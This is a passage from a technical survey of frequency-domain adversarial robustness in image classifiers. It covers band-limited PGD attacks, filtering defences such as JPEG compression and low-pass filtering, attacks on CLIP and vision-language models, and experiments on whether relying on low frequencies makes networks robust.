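Heat maps of other pretrained models also show trade-offs between bands. *FastDINOv2* (2025) changed the order in which training exposes DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns without labels, to different frequencies. Errors fell over much of the spectrum, including a large drop near the centre of the heat map, but rose for some waves in the middle-to-high range. Because the method was not adversarial training, this is evidence only that improving accuracy in one band can reduce it in another.

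The idea behind the heat map also applies to models that give written answers to questions about images. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how well two InternVL3 models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, detect faint patterns at each spatial frequency, then added noise of equal size to one frequency band at a time. Classification accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where the models detected patterns best.

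Comparisons of robustness between large models can mislead if they don't account for input preprocessing, because a difference may come from the preprocessing rather than from the features the models have learned. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP's vision transformers were less robust to Gaussian noise than transformers trained on labelled images. The study traced the difference mainly to the constants used to rescale pixel values before they enter the network, and replacing those constants improved CLIP's robustness.

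Terminology can mislead too. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial fine-tuning" for training on ordinary blur and noise rather than on adversarial examples. It also calls Gaussian blur a low-frequency corruption, whereas Yin and colleagues classify it as largely high-frequency.

Results from CLIP models fine-tuned for CIFAR-10 give a further reason not to expect one frequency preference to suit every corruption. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly these models favoured simple functions. A stronger preference for simplicity helped less on nine CIFAR-10-C corruptions than on a benchmark of other distribution shifts. The paper suggests this is because the corruptions cover a broader range of frequencies than clean images do.

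The shift towards low frequencies after adversarial training therefore extends at least to the first layer of CLIP. The accompanying loss of accuracy in fog and low contrast is well documented for convolutional networks, from the CIFAR-10 models of 2019 to the ImageNet models of 2023. That adversarially trained transformers lose accuracy in the same way is still a prediction, because these studies of recent models measured gradients, filters and responses to artificial waves or noise, but not accuracy in fog after adversarial training. The prediction may not hold, since the network that relied on low frequencies still performed well in fog.

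## Adversarial attacks confined to one frequency band

A Fourier heat map shows how a network responds to waves chosen in advance. An attacker can do more damage by searching a whole frequency band for the combination of waves that best fools a given network on a given image. These attacks test the common belief that a defender can filter out adversarial perturbations because they are high-frequency noise.

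Maiya and colleagues trace this belief to two observations. People cannot see the perturbations, and early defences that blurred or compressed images appeared to work. Neither observation proves the belief, because a smooth perturbation can also be too faint to see, and a filter can stop existing attacks simply because their designers had no reason to evade it.

### The spectrum of PGD perturbations

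Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image and averaged the size of each Fourier coefficient over the perturbations that caused errors. For a network with standard training, the perturbations had about equal energy at all frequencies, so they were high-frequency only relative to photographs. The perturbations for an adversarially trained network had more of their energy at low frequencies, and their average spectrum resembled that of photographs.

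An average spectrum shows which frequencies one attack used. PGD follows the gradient, so it favours the frequencies at which the loss rises fastest, and other adversarial examples may exist at frequencies it did not use. Finding them requires an attack restricted to those frequencies.

### How to confine an attack to a band

Let $D$ be the discrete cosine transform and $M$ a mask that equals 1 for coefficients inside the band and 0 for the others. The part of a perturbation $\delta$ that lies inside the band is

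$$\delta_M=D^{-1}\big(M\odot D(\delta)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each step of a band-limited PGD attack computes the ordinary gradient, transforms it, sets the coefficients outside the band to zero and transforms back. The result, $g_M$, replaces the ordinary gradient in the update.

In an L2 attack, the step is $\alpha\,g_M/\|g_M\|_2$. This rescales $g_M$, which changes the amplitudes of its waves but not their frequencies, so the step stays in the band. Projecting the perturbation back onto the L2 ball also only rescales it, so the finished perturbation stays in the band unless clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 adds other frequencies.

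In an L-infinity attack the step is $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_M)$, and taking the sign creates new frequencies. Suppose that $g_M$ is a single wave with 5 cycles across a wide image. Its sign is a square wave that jumps between +1 and −1, and a square wave is a sum of many sine waves:

$$\mathrm{sign}(\sin t)=\frac{4}{\pi}\Big(\sin t+\tfrac13\sin 3t+\tfrac15\sin 5t+\dots\Big).$$

The original frequency keeps $8/\pi^2$, or about 81 per cent, of the energy. The other 19 per cent leaks to 15 cycles, 25 cycles and so on.

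Filtering the square wave again would remove the leak but break the pixel limit, because the remaining wave has peaks 27 per cent higher than the square wave. Cutting the peaks back to the limit would create new frequencies, so an L-infinity attacker must either shrink the perturbation or accept some leakage. Maiya and colleagues accept the leakage, because keeping the sign step lets them use their method with AutoAttack. Their L-infinity attacks on a band therefore consist mostly of frequencies in that band.

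### Why filtering out high frequencies fails

JPEG compression rounds the cosine coefficients of small image blocks, most coarsely at high frequencies. It can therefore erase a faint, fine-grained perturbation, which is why several teams proposed it as a defence. Yin and colleagues argue against expecting it to stop worst-case attacks. Their heat maps had already shown errors at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who searches the frequencies that survive compression should find errors easily.

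*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) searches for adversarial perturbations by drawing random changes from only the lowest cosine frequencies. It mainly concerns black-box attackers, who must work by trial and error. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and most random changes to them achieve nothing. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 1/64 of the dimensions to search.

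Guo and colleagues first measured how much this restriction lengthens the perturbations needed by an attacker who does have gradients. They used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The table gives the length of the resulting perturbations relative to those from the unrestricted attack, calculated from the mean squared errors that Guo and colleagues report. The last column gives the relative length predicted by Fawzi and colleagues' square-root rule for a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

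| Frequencies kept in each direction | Dimensions | Attack success | Relative length | Relative length in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 | 32 |

The last two measured lengths may understate the perturbation size needed to fool the network, since the attack failed on some images. Even so, the low frequencies contain a disproportionately large share of the directions that fool it.

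Guo and colleagues then restricted two black-box attacks to low frequencies. The boundary attack uses only whether the model's answer has changed. It starts from a misclassified noise image and moves towards the photograph in random steps, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified. Restricting the steps to low frequencies cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. The other attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), uses the loss and estimates its gradient from many small random changes to the image. When NES targeted a particular wrong class, the restriction cut the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

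The first comparison exaggerates the effect of frequency because Guo and colleagues also changed how the boundary attack sets its step size, which reduced its queries per iteration from two to one. After correcting for this, restricting the frequency reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 1.8, the same as for NES.

Guo and colleagues tested the same boundary attack against two defences: JPEG compression at quality level 75 and rounding pixel values to eight brightness levels. The original version made no progress against either. Within 30,000 queries, the low-frequency version reduced the average squared change per pixel value to about 0.001, their threshold for success, without using any information about the defence. On an image of this size, that corresponds to an L2 norm of about 12.

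A filter's success against older attacks was weak evidence about the role of frequency. Maiya and colleagues point out that the opposite test, blocking the low frequencies, cannot be run fairly. It would remove much of the information that identifies the object, so we could not learn anything about the attack from a drop in accuracy.

### Defended ImageNet models

Guo's savings might simply come from searching fewer dimensions, which may let any attacker finish sooner. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this with four masks that each kept the same number of cosine coefficients. One kept the lowest frequencies, one the highest, one a middle band and one a random selection. In the main version, each mask kept the equivalent of 128 by 128 coefficients out of 299 by 299, or 18.3 per cent. They applied the masks to the momentum iterative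 method, an attack related to PGD that accumulates gradients over several steps and had been the best attack in a competition at NeurIPS 2017.

Sharma and colleagues attacked the four best defences from the same competition. Each defence altered the image before passing it to a group of classifiers, and all four groups included the same adversarially trained model. Sharma and colleagues paired each alteration with that model alone. The alterations were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, median smoothing, and a mixture of shifts, zooms and rotations. For comparison, they also attacked NASNet, a network with standard training. They used 1,000 images and an L-infinity limit of 16/255, or 32/255 when the attack aimed at a particular wrong class.

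The low-frequency mask always did better than the other three, so a smaller search space does not explain its success. Against the defended models, it did much better than the unrestricted attack when the attacker prepared the perturbation without the defence in place. In that setting, the denoiser that had won the competition gave the model behind it no extra protection. Against undefended networks, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one. Overall, it succeeded about as often against defended models as against undefended ones, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences relied on perturbations being high-frequency.

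The best low-frequency perturbation cannot be stronger than the best unrestricted one under the same pixel limit, because the unrestricted attacker can also use every low-frequency perturbation. When the low-frequency attack does better, the unrestricted search must have missed a better perturbation. In some of these tests, that search had only one step. In others, the perturbation had to work on a system the attacker had not prepared it for, and a denoiser or a resizing step destroys fine detail more easily than smooth shading. The tests therefore measure how well perturbations survive unfamiliar defences, and only indirectly how many adversarial examples each band contains.

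The adversarially trained model was also weak. With full access and ten steps, the unrestricted attack broke it so consistently that restricting the frequencies brought no further gain. Ford and colleagues had found that two of the four kinds of alteration, random resizing and trained denoisers, did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. NASNet also differs from the defended model in architecture as well as training. The finding is good evidence against the competition's defences but poor evidence about stronger forms of adversarial training.

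Sharma and colleagues got a different result in their own CIFAR-10 test, which attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They used ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and narrowed the band from the full spectrum to the lowest few frequencies.

| Cosine coefficients kept | Share of all coefficients | Success with full access | Success when prepared on another adversarially trained network |
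|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 × 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 6% | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% |

These figures appear to include the 12.9 per cent of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Excluding them, success with full access falls from about 42 to 14 per cent. Narrowing the band only weakened the attack, as expected when the unrestricted search already works well. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to image size, because a 32-by-32-pixel image has a much narrower range of frequencies. But the CIFAR-10 network was also a far better defence, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

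### How the vulnerable band depends on the dataset

Maiya and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using one architecture, ResNet-18. They trained it with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They then attacked each network one cosine frequency at a time, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other two datasets.

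On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard network, and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, standard networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the spectrum without changing that pattern. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the idea that adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity from high to low frequencies arose because researchers relied too heavily on CIFAR-10.

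Image size does not seem to be the cause. When Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and trained new networks on them, the gradients kept similar frequency patterns, which counts against Sharma and colleagues' explanation. A further experiment suggests that the content of the images matters more. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted 90 per cent of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the spectrum, then tested them on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet evidently depend much more on broad structure than those trained on the other two datasets.

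Maiya and colleagues' ImageNet result appears to contradict Sharma and colleagues, who found defended models no safer at low frequencies, but the two teams tested different things. Maiya and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture, using attacks that had full access to each network and a quarter of Sharma and colleagues' perturbation limit. Their result is better evidence on whether adversarial training can protect ImageNet models against low-frequency attacks, and it indicates that such training can.

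The network architecture also matters. Maiya and colleagues checked their gradient results on a second architecture, VGG-16, but it is also a convolutional network. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 transformers in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation* worked mainly at low and middle frequencies, so the high-frequency weakness seen on CIFAR-10 occurs only in certain networks.

### Training against attacks in one band

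Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on band-limited attacks, with one network for each quarter of the spectrum and one for each of the 64 frequencies. They tested every network against attacks at every frequency. Training at a given frequency protected the network at that frequency on all three datasets. Networks trained at middle or high frequencies also withstood attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while those trained at low frequencies gained narrower protection. The separation between frequencies is somewhat inexact because the attack's sign step spreads the perturbation, so a network trained "at one frequency" was also exposed to others.

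Another experiment mixed low- and high-frequency attack steps during training and varied the weight on the low-frequency ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, more weight on low frequencies generally made networks more robust to ordinary PGD but less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, robustness dropped steeply at a weight of 0.9, when the training attack largely ignored frequencies just above the middle of the range. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as the weight increased, because attacks on that dataset also exploit high frequencies. Training against a single band can therefore leave a network vulnerable to attacks in another.

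Yin and colleagues and Maiya and colleagues agree that training on perturbations in a frequency band makes a network more robust in that band. Maiya and colleagues nevertheless present their results as a correction, because they misread Yin and colleagues as claiming that training on low-frequency perturbations does not make a network robust to low frequencies. Yin and colleagues' fog-noise network did gain resistance to low-frequency waves. That resistance did not carry over to fog, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

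### Vision-language models and CLIP

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) used PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 to attack Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, on 400 multiple-choice questions. The attack succeeded 81.25 per cent of the time with no frequency restriction, 79.0 per cent when confined to the low band and 82.25 per cent when confined to the high band.

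With 400 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. The experiment shows that an attacker can succeed in either band, but not that the two bands are equally easy to exploit, because all three attacks changed the model's answer about 95 per cent of the time. That is close to the maximum, so only a smaller perturbation limit could reveal a difference.

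In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie and colleagues varied the limit on perturbation size when attacking CLIP. A low-frequency attack needed a limit of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. They also gradually filtered the middle and high frequencies out of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. As they did so, CLIP's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent pictures) changed slowly for unaltered and noisy pictures but abruptly for those perturbed by PGD or AutoAttack. The misleading part of those perturbations therefore lay mainly in the middle and high frequencies.

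The results for the two models are compatible. A limit of 8/255 is large enough that even an inefficient attack can succeed against an undefended model. At 1/255 or 2/255, only the more efficient attacks work, and CLIP is most vulnerable at middle and high frequencies.

Nie and colleagues' finding that low-frequency attacks are inefficient is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding that they are the most effective, because the first comes from tests on CLIP without a defence and the second applies only to defended models, where fine-grained perturbations were less likely to survive. On undefended networks, Sharma and colleagues also found that the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one.

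The papers also define frequency bands differently. Maiya and colleagues number frequencies as JPEG does, within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, the first step above zero corresponds to 14 cycles across the picture. If the low band of Nie and colleagues, from 0 to 30, counts cycles across the picture, it covers only about six of the 64 block frequencies, whereas Maiya and colleagues call roughly half of the 64 low. A perturbation that Maiya and colleagues call low-frequency could then fall in the middle band of Nie and colleagues. The training data also differ, since CLIP learned from captioned images and the ResNet-18 networks from labelled ones.

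### A filtering defence for CLIP

Nie and colleagues built a defence on their finding. It leaves CLIP's parameters alone and works on each incoming image as follows:

1. Blur the image with a low-pass filter and compare CLIP's embeddings of the original and the blurred version.
2. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, classify the image as it is.
3. Otherwise, treat the image as attacked. Take three gradient steps, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255, to move its embedding towards that of the blurred version and away from its starting point.
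4. Classify the best of the resulting images.

The defence raised CLIP's average accuracy across 16 datasets from about 1 to 58.1 per cent under PGD with a limit of 1/255. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 63.6 to 62.9 per cent. Low-pass filtering, an older idea, reached 34.5 per cent on its own under the same attack, so the gradient steps add a good deal.

These figures probably overestimate robust accuracy. On a dataset of aircraft types, the defended model was 22.7 per cent accurate on unaltered images and 31.2 per cent on attacked ones. Nie and colleagues suggest that a perturbation contains information about the decision boundary that their method can exploit. But an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images. PGD was therefore not the strongest possible attack on the defended model, at least on that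 dataset.

A better attack would mislead CLIP both before and after the blur, so that the two embeddings match and the defence has no effect. Nie and colleagues tried something close to this when they tested changes outside the usual L-infinity ball. One attack adjusted the colours of the whole picture, which blurring does not undo. Accuracy fell to 3.7 per cent with the defence, compared with 2.2 per cent without it. Against a small adversarial patch in one corner, most of which the blur suppresses, accuracy stayed at 57.3 per cent. The defence has the same weakness as JPEG compression, because it relies on the attacker using frequencies that a filter removes.

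### Attacks built from localised waves

An attacker can use both high and low frequencies. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) build perturbations from Gabor functions, which are short ripples that each have a position and a frequency. Unlike a Fourier wave, which covers the whole image, a Gabor function can follow a single edge or patch of texture. The full collection, called a frame, contains more functions than the image has pixels, so the functions overlap.

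Kouni and colleagues replace the Lp ball with a set based on this frame. If $\Psi$ is the matrix that measures how strongly each Gabor function is present in a perturbation, the attacker may use any $\delta$ with

$$\delta^{T}M_D\,\delta\le\varepsilon^2,\qquad M_D=\Psi^{*}W\Psi,$$

where $\Psi^{*}$ is the conjugate transpose of $\Psi$ and $W$ is a diagonal matrix that gives less weight to functions that largely duplicate others. The permitted set is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that reaches further in some directions than in others. The attack itself is PGD with the step and the projection adapted to that shape.

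With full access to a model, the attack succeeded about as often as AutoAttack. Their success rates differed when Kouni and colleagues prepared perturbations on one model and tested them on others. The table shows average success rates in these transfer tests. The two L-infinity attacks had perturbation limits of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. The robust models came from RobustBench and were adversarially trained, some with further defences.

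| Attack | ImageNet, standard models | ImageNet, robust models | CIFAR-100, standard models | CIFAR-100, robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor attack | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| PGD with a Fourier transform | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |

The gap on robust models is large, but the attackers chose from different sets of changes. To make the comparison fair, Kouni and colleagues scaled the ellipsoid to the same volume as the L-infinity cube. However, shapes of equal volume can extend different distances. In two dimensions, an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 0.1 has the same area as a circle of radius 1 and extends ten times as far in one direction. Even an L2 ball with the volume of the ImageNet cube would have a radius of about 2.9, and an attacker could concentrate all of it on a few pixels, changing each by far more than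 the cube's limit of 4/255.

RobustBench models trained for the L-infinity cube are not claimed to be robust outside it, so the Gabor attack does not refute their published robust accuracy. The choice of baseline also favours the new attack. AutoAttack searches for errors in the model it is given and is not designed to find perturbations that transfer to other models. The momentum method that Sharma and colleagues used for transfer attacks would have been a stronger baseline.

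The experiment shows that robustness inside one set of perturbations can fail to extend to another set of the same volume. Testing whether the Gabor functions themselves are responsible would require giving every attack the same permitted set, or training a model against the ellipsoid and attacking it again. Kouni and colleagues propose such training as future work.

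## Whether relying on low frequencies makes a classifier robust

Attackers can find errors in every frequency band, but adversarially trained networks tend to be less sensitive to high frequencies than standard ones. There is good evidence that robust networks rely more on low frequencies, but much less evidence that making a network rely on them makes it robust. Many researchers nevertheless conclude that relying on low frequencies makes a network robust and makes it see more as people do, although people recognise objects mainly from a band well above the lowest frequencies.

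### The correlation between robustness and low frequencies

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) measured a network's frequency preference in two ways. They searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the network and recorded its half-power frequency, below which half of the perturbation's energy lies. They also combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another, and moved the dividing line until the network was equally likely to classify the hybrid as either picture. A lower dividing line means the network needs less of the low-frequency picture to recognise it.

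They began with networks trained to imitate brain activity. One was trained to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and to represent two images similarly when neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) responded to them similarly. Another was trained to classify greyscale TinyImageNet images and to predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1. The frequencies below are in cycles per pixel, with a maximum of 0.5 along a row.

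| Network | Pixel change that fools it half the time | Half-power frequency of the attack | Dividing line in hybrid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1.25/255 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, mouse data | 2.89/255 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1.84/255 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| TinyImageNet, monkey data | 2.46/255 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The mouse data made the network more robust and clearly shifted it towards low frequencies. With the monkey data, the network tolerated perturbations a third larger, but the attack's spectrum barely changed. Mouse neurons prefer about 2.7 cycles per image in these experiments, and monkey neurons about 16.3. Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 encodes other robust features that are not low-frequency.

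In the same measurements on 17 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them public, every network trained for robustness had a lower half-power frequency than the standard ones, and networks with lower half-power frequencies tolerated larger perturbations. The trend for attacks was similar on ImageNet, but two adversarially trained networks did worse than the standard one on common corruptions despite favouring low frequencies.

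More direct evidence comes from removing frequencies. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) kept only the lowest 16 by 16 Fourier coefficients of CIFAR-10 test images, a quarter of the total. An adversarially trained ResNet-20 lost only 2.5 points of accuracy, falling from 76.7 to 74.2 per cent, so it made little use of the higher frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that individual units in robust networks match neurons in monkey V1 more closely in their preferred spatial frequencies than units in non-robust networks do.

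The correlation is weaker when robustness covers more than attacks. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. They measured each network's accuracy on low-pass and high-pass images relative to its accuracy on unaltered ones. Neither measure predicted performance across ordinary photographs, corruptions, sketches and attacks together, although they were surprised to find that reliance on high frequencies correlated with generalisation. Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the others, so a correlation within one group may not hold in the other.

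A network can also show the low-frequency pattern without being very robust. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of a frozen diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. They then attacked the combined network with PGD. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had less high-frequency energy than those for a standard network and resembled those for an adversarially trained one. Yet the diffusion-based classifier was more robust than the standard network only against small perturbations, and it would have needed adversarial training to compete with robust models.

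### Whether a low-frequency preference causes robustness

There is a reasonable theoretical argument that relying on low frequencies should make a classifier robust. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so Li and colleagues expect an image to lie farthest from the boundary between classes along low-frequency directions. Under the $1/f^2$ rule, a one-cycle wave typically has 16 times the amplitude of a 16-cycle wave. If the differences between classes shrink in the same proportion, an attacker needs a change 16 times as large to reverse the difference at one cycle as at 16 cycles.

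But shifting a network's sensitivity from high to low frequencies does not by itself protect it. For a small L2 perturbation, the most an attacker can raise the loss is about

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2=\varepsilon\,\|\hat g\|_2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and $\hat g$ is its Fourier transform. The two lengths are equal by Parseval's identity. If training moves the gradient's energy to lower frequencies but leaves its total length unchanged, the attack is exactly as strong as before. A low-frequency preference helps against such attacks only if the network's overall sensitivity also falls.

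Li and colleagues tested the causal claim by training a ResNet-18 with a fixed Gaussian blur in front of it. A blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$. At their $\sigma=1.5$, the blur preserves 96 per cent of the amplitude of a wave with one cycle across a CIFAR-10 image, 34 per cent at five cycles and almost nothing at 16. They report robustness comparable to the other robust models, although too much blur reduced accuracy on corrupted images. The attack could pass gradients through the blur, so the defence did not depend on hiding gradients.

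However, the blur in that experiment changes more than which frequencies the network relies on. It shrinks every high-frequency perturbation before it reaches the network, whatever the network has learned. It also alters the gradients used in training and attack, which makes the cause of the improvement hard to isolate.

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, added a penalty that pushed the gradient's spectrum towards low frequencies, without changing the images. They used it both in standard training and in adversarial training with a one-step attack, which takes less compute than PGD but often produces networks that PGD can break. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 8/255.

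| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 0% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 48.7% |
| Standard with penalty | 93.1% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.5% | 54.3% |
| One-step adversarial | 84.8% | 0.01% | 63.0% | 44.1% | 69.4% |
| One-step adversarial with penalty | 79.9% | 46.3% | 56.6% | 42.0% | 76.6% |
| PGD adversarial | 79.3% | 49.6% | 56.4% | 41.2% | 75.2% |

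In standard training, the low-frequency penalty did not improve robustness to PGD, and the same was true on three other datasets. In one-step adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 46.3 per cent, but it may have done so by repairing a fault in one-step training. GradAlign, which encourages gradients to align throughout the allowed ball and does not target any frequency, reached 47.0 per cent in the same setting. Reversing the penalty to favour high frequencies improved accuracy in fog and low contrast but lowered it in noise, so frequency preference seems to have a causal effect on robustness to corruptions.

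A later part of the diffusion study also distinguishes low sensitivity from a preference for low frequencies. Huang and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that rewarded a classifier for matching the diffusion model's internal activity. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 63.4 to 64.1 per cent. The classifier's gradients became smaller overall and shrank most at low frequencies, where they had been largest, so it became more robust while becoming less sensitive to low frequencies in absolute terms. When the classifier instead matched a network trained to label noisy images, it became more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and its robust accuracy fell to 62.6 per cent.

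### The frequencies people use

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured the frequencies that people and networks need with critical band masking, a method from hearing research. The idea is that noise at a given frequency interferes with recognition only if the observer depends on that frequency. The experiment worked as follows:

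1. Turn ImageNet photographs grey and reduce their contrast to 20 per cent.
2. Add Gaussian noise confined to one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide. An octave is a doubling of frequency.
3. Ask the observer to choose among 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock.
4. For each band, find the noise strength at which accuracy drops to 50 per cent.
5. Fit a bell-shaped curve to these thresholds and take its width at half its height.

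The test covered 14 people and 76 networks. The curve for the averaged human results was 1.00 octave wide and centred on 39.6 cycles per image, spanning 28 to 56. People use a similarly narrow band for letters and striped patterns. The one-octave width is only approximate, because the noise bands were themselves an octave wide, and averaging the widths of the curves fitted to each person gives $1.43\pm0.54$ octaves.

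The highest frequency along a row of a 224-pixel image is 112 cycles, so the human band is the second-highest octave. A network that relied only on the lowest frequencies would therefore not use the information people depend on most. People can still recognise blurred pictures, but low-frequency noise does little to impair their recognition when finer detail is available.

All the networks had wider frequency bands than people did, from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The networks were therefore disrupted by noise at higher and lower frequencies that people could ignore. In a series of ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, stronger training widened the band.

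Part of that widening may come from the test. If a network scores only slightly above the 50 per cent threshold without noise, a little noise in almost any frequency band will push it below, so its band will look wide. Because adversarially trained networks do badly at low contrast, Gavrikov and Keuper measured accuracy relative to each network's score without noise. Subramanian and colleagues report in their main text that the ResNet-50 with an L2 training limit of 1 has the widest band of all, but their appendix lists it, along with the ResNet-50s with limits of 3 and 5, among the networks that scored too low to test.

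The relation between bandwidth and robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. Among adversarially trained networks, those with wider bands were more robust to PGD at an L-infinity limit of 0.1, about 25/255. At the more usual limit of 4/255, bandwidth and robustness were not significantly correlated. Subramanian and colleagues think the networks differed too little under the weaker attack for a correlation to be detected. They suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust, although the trend among their adversarially trained networks was the opposite.

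### Networks guided by human brain activity

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reliance on low frequencies or the human band could explain why imitating brain activity makes networks robust. ResNet-18 networks learned to classify 50 ImageNet categories, each while also learning to match brain-scan responses from one of seven regions along the ventral visual stream, the brain pathway that supports object recognition. Control networks had no such guidance, or were given random signals or responses to the wrong pictures instead. Matching later regions made the networks more robust.

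To estimate reliance, they ran PGD with a limit of 4/255 and calculated what share of each successful perturbation's energy fell in each octave. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack size, from 1/255 to 7/255. They then correlated the changes in both quantities, relative to the unguided network, across ten networks.

| Frequency band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
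|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

These correlations are weak evidence of causation. Networks guided by later brain regions differ from the others in many ways, and anything that changes steadily along the visual stream will correlate with robustness. The energy shares also add up to 100 per cent, so a decrease at the highest frequencies must be matched by an increase elsewhere. The correlation for 7 to 14 cycles, with a p-value of 0.033, would not be significant after correcting for testing six bands.

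### Phase scrambling

Shao and colleagues therefore directly changed how much the classifier relied on different frequencies. Each Fourier coefficient of an image describes a wave, with an amplitude $A$ that gives its strength and a phase $\phi$ that sets the position of its crests. Edges and outlines appear where waves of many frequencies line up. Randomising the phases destroys these structures but keeps the energy at every frequency.

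A mask $M$ controls which frequencies stay intact, with 1 for frequencies to keep and 0 for those to scramble. With a random phase $\phi_r$ for each coefficient, the altered image is

$$x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(A\,e^{i\phi'}\big),\qquad \phi'=\arg\!\big(M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\big).$$

Values of $M$ between 0 and 1 scramble the phase partially. The main experiments applied this treatment to 30 or 50 per cent of the training images and left the test images unaltered. In the treated images, the intact band keeps its useful structure while the other frequencies contain meaningless patterns of equal energy, so training discourages the network from relying on the scrambled frequencies. Blurring has a weaker effect because it only removes fine detail from some images and leaves that detail useful in the others. When Shao and colleagues tried ordinary filtering, the shifts in reliance were less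 precise and robustness did not improve.

| Frequencies left intact in altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles | lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Below 3.5 cycles | similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies under a Gaussian mask | similar or slightly higher |
| Either below 3.5 or 28 to 56, chosen for each image | lower |
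| All except 28 to 56 | lower |
| All except those below 3.5 | lower by a larger amount |

Attack spectra confirmed that the networks had shifted towards the intended bands. In the brain-guided networks, increased reliance on the human band had correlated almost perfectly with robustness, but training networks directly to rely on that band made them easier to attack.

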